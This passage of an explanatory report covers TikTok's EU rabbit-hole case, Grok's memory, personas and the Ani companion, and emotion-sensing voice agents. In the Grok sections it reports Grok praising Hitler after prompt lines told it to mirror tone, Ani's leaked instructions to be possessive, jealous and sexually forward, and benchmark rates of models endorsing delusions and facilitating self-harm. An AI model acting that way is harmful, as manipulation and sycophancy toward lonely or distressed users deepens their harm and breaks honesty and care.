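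The article covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects. A company can therefore break the law by failing to examine a plausible risk properly, even if nobody has shown that the harm occurred. Proving such a failure requires much less evidence than establishing clinical harm, for which researchers need long-term comparisons.

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the identified risks. Its examples include redesigning a service and testing and adapting its recommender system. Companies must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, which matters when the videos are legal.

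The Act requires each company to pay for an independent audit every year and to publish its risk assessment and the audit report, although it may remove confidential information. The company must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

### Addictive design and children's accounts

The Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. On 6 February 2026, it published its preliminary finding on addictive design, which covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts people in "autopilot mode".

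The Commission criticised TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's safeguards weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and the parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change the recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

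The second finding, on 24 July, concerns who can see a child's account and has little to do with how the feed adapts. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) reports that children aged 13 to 15 can easily switch their accounts from private to public. Strangers can also find private accounts through other users' lists of followers, according to *EU warns TikTok over child safety lapses* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The Commission wants safer default settings. TikTok said it would review the findings and keep working with the Commission.

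### The rabbit-hole finding

The third finding, published on 6 November as press release IP/26/2361, goes to the heart of how the feed learns. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* summarises the argument, and Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the release at greater length. The reasoning runs as follows:

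1. TikTok personalises the feed using behaviour such as watching and liking.
2. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more of them.
3. Long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health, especially among children and vulnerable adults.
4. TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm leads people into such runs.
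5. TikTok's safeguards and user controls do not do enough to prevent them.

Investigators chose to examine legal videos that followed TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" videos. Officials said such videos could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The team obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said they had enough evidence without the exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also means independent researchers can't check the results.

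TikTok's 2025 risk assessment discusses "Concentrated Content", its term for similar videos that comply with the rules but may harm well-being if someone sees them repeatedly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) criticises how TikTok assessed this risk. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also included overuse and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high risk before safeguards and medium after them. The assessment contains little information about how often the feed recommends similar videos after a first viewing, or whether they become more extreme.

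TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company doesn't state how much repetition it allows. To support its lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these figures don't measure dispersion, which applies to videos that stay on the platform. A user could still see five permitted videos in a row on the same theme, however many forbidden ones TikTok removed. The assessment also measures user controls by how many people use them rather than by their effect on the feed.

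TikTok may already have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, was in that group. His death alone can't show whether the changes would have made a difference. But if TikTok assigned users to the group at random, comparing the group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure.

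The Commission considers the existing safeguards ineffective. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, this is because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' choices to see less of something. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to:

- rely more on people's explicit preferences
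- disable viewing time as an indicator for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gave users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok did not identify a specific error in its published statement.

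### How the claims compare with outside audits

Outside audits support the Commission's account of how the feed responds to viewing. In the test by Jamie and colleagues, lingering on mental-health videos was enough for the feed to keep showing them. Amnesty International has reported that some child accounts' feeds went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including videos on suicidal thoughts, in under an hour.

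The audits give less support to the idea that feeds keep narrowing indefinitely. In the experiments by Baumann and colleagues, the feeds narrowed and then settled into a mix in which at least a third of videos were still off topic. The Commission's case depends on repetition, not on each video being more extreme than the last, so this finding doesn't refute it. Someone who watches about 90 videos a day, the median, would see about 40 on mental health if that topic made up a stable 45% of their feed.

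The evidence on "Not interested" is more favourable to TikTok than the Commission's description suggests. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, pressing the button usually worked better than skipping, even though the accounts had watched each unwanted video first. If TikTok always put viewing time ahead of a user's choice, the button should have had very little effect.

But in a third of the runs, the topic came back after the accounts started watching it again. This fits a system in which an explicit rejection carries substantial weight but later viewing can outweigh it, at least in some cases.

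The Commission could still be right that the button loses its effect. The audit followed each account for only 400 videos after the account first rejected a topic, or four to five days' viewing at the median pace. It also didn't test sadness or self-harm as topics. Mental-health videos may be harder to get rid of, as the Washington Post's analysis of real viewing histories suggested.

The Commission has the stronger argument on ease of use, because a button hidden in a menu isn't intuitive for someone who doesn't know it exists.

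There is less public evidence for the claim about mental health. Test accounts can't provide it, and the experiments on real users leave open whether a minority is badly harmed. The Commission may have stronger evidence in its file. To establish a breach of Article 34, though, it has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that TikTok's assessment of it was inadequate. TikTok's own discussion of Concentrated Content makes it hard for the company to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

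### What could replace watch time

One reading of "disabling viewing time" is that TikTok would stop rewarding predicted viewing time in the ranking score. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the comic sketch would then outrank the upsetting confession by 2.0 to 1.3.

The model could still learn from viewing time after such a change. If people who linger on sad videos also tend to like them, a history of lingering would raise the predicted chance of a like, and sad videos might still rank highly. To prevent this, TikTok would also have to remove viewing time from the history the model uses. That would be a much larger change, because the system would then have almost nothing to learn from a person who scrolls without pressing anything.

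A feed could instead rely on preferences that users state explicitly, but most people rarely state them. TikTok already asks new users to choose topics, though they can skip this step, and lets users block keywords. A feed that relied heavily on such tools would suit people who use them, but everyone else might get a more generic feed, closer to a list of what is popular.

Written requests could make explicit preferences more informative. In October 2026 Meta let Facebook users steer their feeds by writing what they want to see, though only "within reason", as *Don't Like Your Facebook Feed?* (Bell, 2026) puts it. Someone could ask for recipes but nothing about losing weight, which is hard to express through likes and skips. People can also ask for something different from what their behaviour suggests, such as no more diet videos even though they tend to watch them to the end. How much control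 this gives them depends on how long a request lasts and whether it still applies when they later linger on the videos they asked to avoid.

People do not always ask for what is good for them. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely want more diet videos, and a feed that followed stated preferences would supply them. Following stated preferences can also narrow a feed. In a simulation by Milli and colleagues, it removed posts from political opponents.

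In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues that feeds should follow users' expressed preferences by default, so that users don't have to find the right setting. The default matters because few people change settings. But this change would also make the feed less responsive for people who are happy with the current one.

No published experiment shows how much less time people would spend on TikTok if its feed stopped using viewing time. In Kalra's experiment in India, people spent 35% less time on the platform studied when a random feed replaced their personalised one. TikTok would lose only one signal, so the drop should be smaller. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed on X and found no detectable drop in time spent there, which suggests that a targeted change can have little effect on use. However, hostile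 posts are a small part of most X feeds, while viewing time affects every recommendation TikTok makes.

Narrower remedies might achieve much of what the Commission wants. TikTok could make "Not interested" last until the user withdraws it, so that a few weak moments wouldn't bring a topic back. This would address the relapses in the Northeastern audit. The main drawback is that people who change their minds would have to say so. It also wouldn't help users who never press the button.

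TikTok could protect those users by limiting how many videos on a sensitive theme appear in a given stretch of the feed, and publishing the limit. It could also ignore viewing time only for those themes. Both options require software that reliably recognises the themes, and the language model in the audit by Jamie and colleagues did not. A limit based on unreliable labels would also restrict videos that help people cope and harmless videos that the software misclassified. TikTok has far more data to build a better classifier, but it would still need regular testing to show how many mistakes it makes.

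A fixed limit also overrides the choice of an adult who wants to watch sad videos. That is easier to justify for children, or when the user can see the limit and turn it off. A "Not interested" button with a lasting effect doesn't raise this problem, because it enforces a decision the user has already made.

### What happens next

TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. In mid-November, Dittmer wrote that TikTok still had to respond formally. The Commission has not reached a final decision and may still change its conclusions. In February, Isola told Stokel-Walker that previous proceedings under the Act had taken a year or more.

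If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker applies that limit to the turnover of the parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine would then be about $11 billion. Actual fines can be far lower. The Commission fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, according to *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (Daher, 2026). A case can also end without a fine, as one did that month when TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency.

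The case could affect other companies before it is over. Officials acknowledged that other platforms also lead users into rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok. They also said the investigation had directly inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September. That part would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Because of the word "solely", a feed could comply by giving explicit preferences a minor role while still relying mainly on viewing time.

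In the United States, the main pressure on platform design has come from lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether constitutional protection for free speech covers algorithms that respond only to how people behave online. Fourteen states sued TikTok that October, and state trial courts have since let nearly all of those cases proceed despite TikTok's attempts to have them dismissed. The feed's dependence on behaviour, which troubles the Commission, has therefore also weakened one of TikTok's defences in America. TikTok has settled some disputes before a verdict, including one shortly before the Commission's February finding. It also settled a case in Alabama, although Commission officials told journalists that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. Settlements leave open whether a feed injured anyone, which a person suing for an injury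 would normally have to prove to a jury.

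## Grok as a chatbot and companion

Chatbot users often say outright what they want, how they feel and what is happening in their lives, whereas TikTok has to infer what people want from their behaviour. Grok is a useful example of how a chatbot can use this information because journalists have obtained some of the hidden instructions that shape its replies.

SpaceX bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026. The company was later renamed SpaceXAI and then, in October, SpaceXSI. It launched the Grok 4.6 model in August (GadgetBond, *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6, built for long-running AI agents*, 2026), and Grok 4.8 was reportedly still in beta testing in late November (Big Hat Group, *xAI Weekly*, 2026). *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reports that people have millions of spoken conversations a day with Grok in Tesla cars alone.

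The company also offers Grok Bot, a set of agents that keep working between sessions (SpaceXAI, *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents*, 2026). In October, Elon Musk said Grok Bot would also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). A reply under the Grok name may therefore come from another company's model.

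### How one message affects later replies

The input to a chatbot's model usually starts with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company writes and users don't normally see. Stored memories and the conversation so far come next. xAI's *Model Capabilities*, a guide for developers, advises writing a voice agent's system prompt in the second person ("You are...").

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he moved to a new city last month and finds the evenings lonely. His message makes comforting words more likely in the reply. The system prompt affects what kind of comfort he gets. A general assistant might suggest joining a club, while a character instructed to act as his girlfriend might offer to keep him company. If he asks for a film recommendation ten minutes later, his message about being lonely is still part of the input and may affect the choice of film.

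When he closes the conversation, its text doesn't automatically carry over to the next one, but the service may have stored a short memory, such as "moved recently, lonely in the evenings". This memory is separate from the model's parameters, which stay the same throughout. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail and selects what seems relevant to each reply. Three weeks later, the man opens a new conversation and asks what to do on Friday. If the service inserts the memory, the assistant might suggest a board-game night for newcomers, and the girlfriend character might tell him she has been looking forward to their evening together. Without the memory, neither reply would take his loneliness into account.

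By then he may have made friends. In the earlier watch-time example, each new video slightly reduced the weight of old evidence, but a written memory keeps its full weight until someone or something changes it.

A long conversation can also change a chatbot's replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) draws on real chats by 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed parts of these chats to newer models and had each model write the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of replies. With 350 earlier messages added to the input, it failed in 41%.

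### What Grok stores and what users can change

xAI added memory to Grok in April 2025, as Dataconomy (2025) reported. Users could see what Grok had remembered and delete individual items, according to Maginative's *xAI Upgrades Grok with Personalized Memory and Custom Workspaces*. The feature was not available in the EU or the UK at launch (The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*). These details come from press reports, because xAI's own list of answers for consumers, dated the following month, doesn't mention memory.

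That list, published by xAI (2025), does cover personality. Users can pick a persona or ask for one, such as a "fun" uncle, a wizard or an "unhinged" amateur comedian. The list also describes most of the controls below.

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Memory switch | Turns memory off |
| "Personalize Grok using X" | Lets Grok draw on the user's X data, or stops it |
| "Improve the model" | Lets xAI train on new conversations, or stops it |
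| Private Chat | Keeps a conversation out of the history and out of training |
| Delete conversation | Removes it from xAI's systems within 30 days |

xAI may keep deleted conversations for safety or legal reasons, or once it has separated them from the user's account. It may also train on a user's ratings of replies, even if the user has opted out of training.

Grok could have a lot of information about a person from X before they type anything. According to X's help page on Grok, the platform may share a user's profile, posts, engagement and interests with xAI, along with their past exchanges with Grok, to make conversations "more relevant and engaging". The posts someone likes in the feed can therefore influence how the chatbot talks to them.

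It is unclear whether this sharing is on by default. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* described bringing X data, including date of birth and post history, into an xAI account as opt-in. Storyboard18's *How to stop Grok from using your X data and photos* reports that Grok uses linked X data by default. Either way, users can switch the sharing off.

These controls cover the information Grok has about a user but not the system prompt, which is the set of instructions xAI places before the user's messages. xAI tells users that they "direct the interaction", but they normally can't see these instructions.

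### What a few hidden lines can do

xAI itself has provided the clearest evidence that a short instruction can change Grok's behaviour. In July 2025 the @grok account, which replies to people's posts on X, praised Hitler and made other offensive remarks. To find the cause, the company ran experiments in which it removed parts of the system prompt. Willison (2025) reproduces its explanation, which blamed three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are "politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

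An instruction to match the user's tone makes a hateful reply to a hateful post more likely, though it would often be harmless with a sad or cheerful user.

Personas can have a similar effect. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) compared several chatbots' answers to questions about conspiracy theories. It found that Grok-2 Mini, an older model, stood out in its "Fun Mode" for often joking about serious topics and playing down concerns about conspiracist views.

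### Ani and the affection score

xAI launched its animated companions on 14 July 2025, initially for paying subscribers, who had to turn them on in the settings (Gizmodo). A companion chatbot is a conversational agent presented as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. Ani is a 22-year-old anime woman in gothic dress. A foul-mouthed red panda called Bad Rudy launched with her, according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, and a male romantic character, Valentine, is also available.

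Ani reportedly keeps an affection score that depends on how the user behaves. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a 2025 New York Times article, Conger cites online guides that say users earn points for long conversations, for sharing hopes and dreams and for remembering earlier topics. Higher levels unlock more sexual content. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, an unofficial guide from a software company, gives the score's range as −10 to +15. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan's documentation, lists lingerie as unlocking at level 5, and Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* cites an X user who described a "LVL 5" mode on launch day.

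The guides broadly agree that there are levels, but their range is much less certain. xAI did not respond when Conger asked about the chatbots and has not confirmed the numbers.

If the guides are right, the score measures behaviour rather than emotion. A lonely person who talks for hours and confides in Ani would gain points quickly, but so would someone who did the same out of curiosity. Users don't see the score a feed uses to rank posts, whereas Ani's visible levels give them a reason to keep talking and to reveal more about themselves.

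Ani's instructions are better documented. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the system prompts for Ani and for therapist, doctor and conspiracy theorist personas. The Washington Post later obtained source code from the site and verified it. The Post's 2026 article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that the code included instructions for Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and to shout expletives when jealous. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". xAI did not respond to the Post's questions.

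*xAI Ani System Prompt*, a longer copy on a third-party website, contains the same lines about adoration and jealousy. This makes it more credible, though nobody has verified the rest. The copy describes Ani as the user's girlfriend in a "codependent" relationship and instructs her to start most of the sexual content herself. It doesn't mention an affection score, so the app would have to keep one separately.

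Parts of the copy seem to change with circumstances, as it has placeholders for the time of day, Ani's clothes and whether music is playing. The English version specifies a happy, curious voice, while the Chinese version on the same page specifies a soft, relaxed one. The app may insert a different line about tone as the relationship develops, but this is a guess based on one unofficial copy.

Conger interviewed a married user, Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. He came to regret their sexual conversations and told the chatbot he wanted no more intimacy. It swore at him and expressed jealousy, consistent with its reported instructions. Telling a feed to stop is also an explicit signal, but in the audits of TikTok it usually had some effect, whereas Carlos's request set off an argument. He eventually deleted his chat history, which in effect erased Ani's memory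 of him.

Ani's jealousy is easier to defend as fiction before the user steps out of the story and asks for something else. People enjoy jealous characters in novels, and a user who turns on a jealous girlfriend may want exactly that. Ani's instructions also bear on whether this behaviour is manipulation, which Susser and colleagues define as intentional as well as covert. Someone wrote the jealousy into Ani's prompt, which is evidence of intent, whereas the intentions of a feed's designers are hard to show.

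The Post also reports a possible commercial motive. Two people told the paper that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Like watch time, the measure is flawed because it counts an hour of comfort the same as an hour of arguing with a jealous Ani.

### Does Grok detect emotion?

xAI's descriptions of its voice products concern the emotion in Grok's voice, not the user's. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025) offers developers "expressive" voices and cues that make Grok whisper, sigh or laugh, and xAI's *Grok Voice* lists similar tags for tone and pauses. Ani's reported instructions likewise include a list of feelings that she can display, such as shyness and frustration.

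The most direct claim that Grok detects users' emotions comes from LiveKit, a business partner that sells tools for building voice agents. LiveKit says Grok can detect "frustration or satisfaction in a caller's tone" and adjust its response. The claim is marketing, and LiveKit gives no accuracy figures with it. The tests that Riley reports for Grok Voice 3.0 cover reasoning, task success, listeners' preferences and handling of interruptions, but they don't show whether the model can detect that a caller is upset.

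Grok may pick up something from a person's tone of voice, because a model that takes in speech directly could learn from tone without a separate emotion detector. However, X's help page describes transcribing voice input on its platform. A transcript would lose most of the tone but keep the words, which can be enough for a gentle reply. Grok is documented to respond to emotional language and to express emotion, but not to recognise emotion.

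### How Grok compares with other models

Moore and colleagues' test, published in August 2026, includes the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, which answers without first working through the problem in writing. The researchers gave each model 589 conversation histories, mostly from chats with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another model judged the replies. The table shows how often four of the tested models displayed five of the behaviours assessed.

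| Behaviour in the reply | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing grand significance, such as to the user's ideas | 49.1% | 6.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% |
| Endorsing a delusion | 62.3% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% |
| Expressing romantic interest | 71.9% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% |
| Facilitating self-harm | 7.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Discouraging self-harm | 37.4% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% |

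Across all 18 models and settings, Grok had the highest rates of endorsing delusions, expressing romantic interest and facilitating self-harm. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for sycophancy overall, and Grok was in the upper half for discouraging self-harm.

These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose passages in which a chatbot had already behaved badly. The self-harm figure is based on only 21 histories from five people. OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, and the judge was an OpenAI model that agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. It might have favoured replies from OpenAI's models, but such a bias would hardly explain a gap as wide as 62% to 1%.

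Whether Grok's app would do better or worse is unknown. Moore and colleagues tested the model through the developer interface, without stored memories or Ani's instructions. When they reran GPT-4o this way, it endorsed delusions in 37% of replies, compared with 85% in the original chats. Part of that gap arose because they had picked the worst passages, but they suggest that memory and system prompts in the real product may also have contributed. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 the month the study came out, so the results are for an older model.

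### Age checks and evidence of harm

xAI's 2025 consumer answers set the minimum age for Grok at 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17. They warn that some features may produce coarse language or "sexual situations", and urge parents to monitor teenagers' use. For Ani and Valentine, Conger found that users had to enter a birth year showing they were over 18. A child can get past such a check by typing a different year.

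In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, Meta and ten other companies, urging them to do more to protect children from erotic AI content. Musk publicly defended the companions by predicting that they would strengthen people's real-world connections and, "counter-intuitively", raise the birth rate. The Post's sources said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and the company began recruiting more after a scandal over sexualised images in January 2026.

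There is little evidence that Grok has damaged anyone's mental health. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) classifies the leaked prompts as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but not confirmed. The people whose chats Moore and colleagues used had mostly been talking to OpenAI's models. Individual accounts of the companions are mixed. Carlos had regrets, but Vivian, who talked to Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, told Conger that she had become happier and more creative and had started writing poetry again.

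There seems to be no controlled trial of either character. xAI could run one by removing the lines about jealousy for a random half of consenting adult users, then comparing how lonely the two groups felt and how easily they could stop.

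## Voice agents that estimate emotion

Hume AI sells other companies a component for recognising how a user feels, called the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI). EVI scores the emotional expression in a caller's voice, then adapts what a voice agent says and how it sounds. No public document shows that TikTok, X or Grok has such a component.

### From sound to reply

A transcript leaves out prosody, which Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI* defines as the pitch, pace, rhythm, loudness and emphasis of speech. Suppose a caller says "I'm fine, just cancel it" in a shaky voice. According to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* and Hume AI's *Prompt Engineering for EVI*, the system works roughly as follows:

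1. EVI transcribes the words and measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of the voice.
2. It scores 48 expressions, such as anxiety and amusement, and ranks them by confidence.
3. It adds the top three to the transcript as text. The language model might receive the caller's words followed by "very anxious, quite sad, quite distressed".
4. The language model writes a reply, and Hume's speech model speaks it in a suitable tone, such as a sympathetic one for sadness or an apologetic one for frustration.

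The agent's instructions determine what it does with a label. Hume's sample prompt tells the language model to sympathise with someone who sounds sad, calm someone who sounds extremely angry and entertain someone who sounds very bored. It also tells the model to point out when a caller's words and tone don't match. A developer could instead have the agent alert staff whenever a caller sounds frustrated.

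EVI 3 doesn't need the labels in text form when it runs entirely on Hume's own speech-language model, which Hume AI says handles expressions "natively". The newer EVI 4-mini requires an outside language model, which gets information about the caller's tone only through the added text.

### What the labels mean

LAION's *Empathic-Insight-Voice-Small* is a set of openly available models that score emotion in speech. A speech-recognition model turns the audio into an embedding, and a separate small network for each emotion turns the embedding into an intensity score. Training models to produce these scores requires labelled recordings.

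The emotion labels in speech datasets rarely come from asking speakers how they felt. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) brings together 35 datasets in 15 languages. Seven contain natural speech, such as podcasts and talk shows, labelled with the emotion listeners heard. The other 28 contain acted speech, mostly labelled with the emotion the actor meant to express.

Hume has used several kinds of emotion label. In 2024 VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o Voice Mode* reported that the company trained its model on recordings matched with speakers' own reports of their emotions. In October 2026 Hume launched a separate measurement service with 414 emotion tags for speech. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), the service's scores estimate how people would probably perceive an expression. The emotion-labelled training data contains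 more than 270 hours of mostly performed speech. Hume AI's *About the Science* acknowledges that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind".

Listeners also disagree about which emotion they hear. At least five people label each clip in MSP-Podcast, a widely used collection of natural speech. If they can't agree on an emotion, the clip gets the label "No Agreement", and a 2025 competition left such clips out of its test, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). Scores from that test therefore measure performance on the clearer cases, but a voice agent also has to handle callers whose emotions are unclear.

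Some researchers instead keep the listeners' disagreement in the labels. If one listener hears a neutral voice, two hear anger and two hear sadness, Zhang and colleagues record the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 rather than choosing one label. A model can then learn that a voice is ambiguous.

### How accurate the estimates are

*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 280 recordings of people performing one of seven emotions. The scripts suited several emotions, so the words were little help in identifying the one being performed. Random guessing would be correct 14.3% of the time. The table shows the percentage of recordings that each of four systems identified correctly.

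| System | All clips | Neutral | Angry | Sad | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 32.5 |
| Hume's prosody model | 38.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 37.9 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 27.9 | 87.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 10.0 |

Across all six systems, 45% of the answers were "neutral", although only one in seven clips was neutral. A system that overuses "neutral" would seem accurate on a typical day of calm calls but miss many of the frightened callers. The test was also made easier by clips with no background noise and only General American accents. Hume's result may understate its model's accuracy, because the researchers had to convert the model's own labels into their seven.

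Hume's researchers found a similar weakness in models from other companies. In their *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), the best model chose the exact label from a list of 48 for only 22.7% of clips. Many of the labels have similar meanings, so some of the wrong answers may have been close. When asked which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, the best model was right 88.5% of the time. An agent might therefore be better at noticing that a caller has started to sound more upset than at naming the emotion.

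Emotion is generally harder to recognise in natural speech than in acted speech. Zhang and colleagues tested two open models without extra training and found that they did worse than specialised systems on all 30 datasets where a comparison was possible. Changing the wording of the prompt moved one model's F1 score, averaged over the emotions, by more than 20 percentage points on 11 of the 35 datasets.

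Hume reports a test of 26 models on about 1,200 synthetic face images that psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. Hume says its own model came first. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored an AUC of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, synthetic faces are a poor guide to how any of these models would perform on a video call.

In text conversations, recognising an emotion and responding well to it are separate skills. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) found that models that were good at identifying emotional cues often responded with stock reassurance and lists of solutions, however intense the conversation was.

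The way people interpret emotion in the voice seems to be only partly shared across cultures. Hume AI cites research in which English-speaking listeners in the United States and India distinguished at least 12 shared emotional meanings in prosody. In a study of laughs, sighs and other vocal bursts across five countries, some meanings were shared and others were specific to a culture. A model trained mainly on one group's judgements could therefore interpret some of another group's expressions well and misread others.

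Accent can also cause errors earlier, during transcription. Ayllon and colleagues found that even strong transcription systems made 1.5 to 2 times as many word errors on English from places where it is mainly a second language, such as India and Nigeria, as on native English. If the emotion label is also wrong, the agent has little information it can use to correct either error.

### Models that hear the voice directly

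Some newer voice agents use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech, with no separate emotion detector. Information about the user's tone may be spread across the model's internal calculations, where a developer can't easily read it or write rules for it.

A model that can process the sound of a voice won't necessarily use it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four real-time voice systems play an emergency dispatcher calling someone back. The person was crying but insisted nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, just as they did when the person sounded calm. Yet three of the four could usually identify the distress when the researchers asked about it directly.

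Instructions helped in some situations. In another scenario, where a frightened customer authorised a bank transfer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at first approved the transfer every time, but escalated it every time after the researchers told it not to rely on the words alone. Given the same instruction in the emergency scenario, the four systems still ended 19 of 20 calls. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt* argues that no prompt can make a model detect something it wasn't trained to detect. That may be true, but these systems often detected the distress and failed to act on it.

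The voices in that experiment were synthetic and the runs were few. A larger test, also mostly with synthetic speech, supports the same conclusion. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) used 183 scenarios in which the words stayed the same and the right action depended only on the sound. When the sound indicated that the caller needed protection, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a system that read only a transcript.

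When the four leading systems recognised panic, gasping or grief in a speaker's voice, they still acted on the words alone in only 6% of cases. They did so in 52% of cases when they recognised quieter states such as confusion and resignation.

Mangla also found support for Hume's method of passing a description of the voice to a language model as text. On emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule, a text-only model with such a description chose correctly 76% of the time, while no audio model without help exceeded 57%. But Mangla took the descriptions from the design of each clip, so they were always right. A real product would get them from a detector like those in the table above.

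### Whether emotion can be read from expression

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published the best-known objection in a 2019 review of research on facial expressions. They argued that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and make that face for other reasons, such as scowling when they concentrate. Expressions also vary with culture and situation, so a system that accurately detects a scowl may still be wrong about whether the person is angry.

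The review was about faces, but its argument also applies to voices, since a shaky voice can come from fear, cold or illness. The objection would still apply to a system that matched listeners' judgments more closely, because the listeners could be wrong too. Russell, Bachorowski and Fernandez Dols similarly argue that a listener does more than decode a message from the speaker.

Defenders of these systems can reply that people often act on uncertain impressions. A good receptionist who thinks a caller sounds upset slows down and asks a question, which does little harm if the impression is wrong. Hume's claim to estimate what listeners perceive is also more modest than a claim to read feelings, and researchers can test it. This defence is reasonable for gentle, reversible responses but much weaker for decisions such as refusing a payment or assessing an employee.

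An inaccurate estimate can also influence someone. If EVI labels a tired caller "very bored", an agent following the sample prompt would try to entertain them without mentioning the label directly. The caller may notice an oddly cheerful reply but has no way to correct the mistake behind it, so a hidden wrong label may matter as much for their autonomy as a correct one.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

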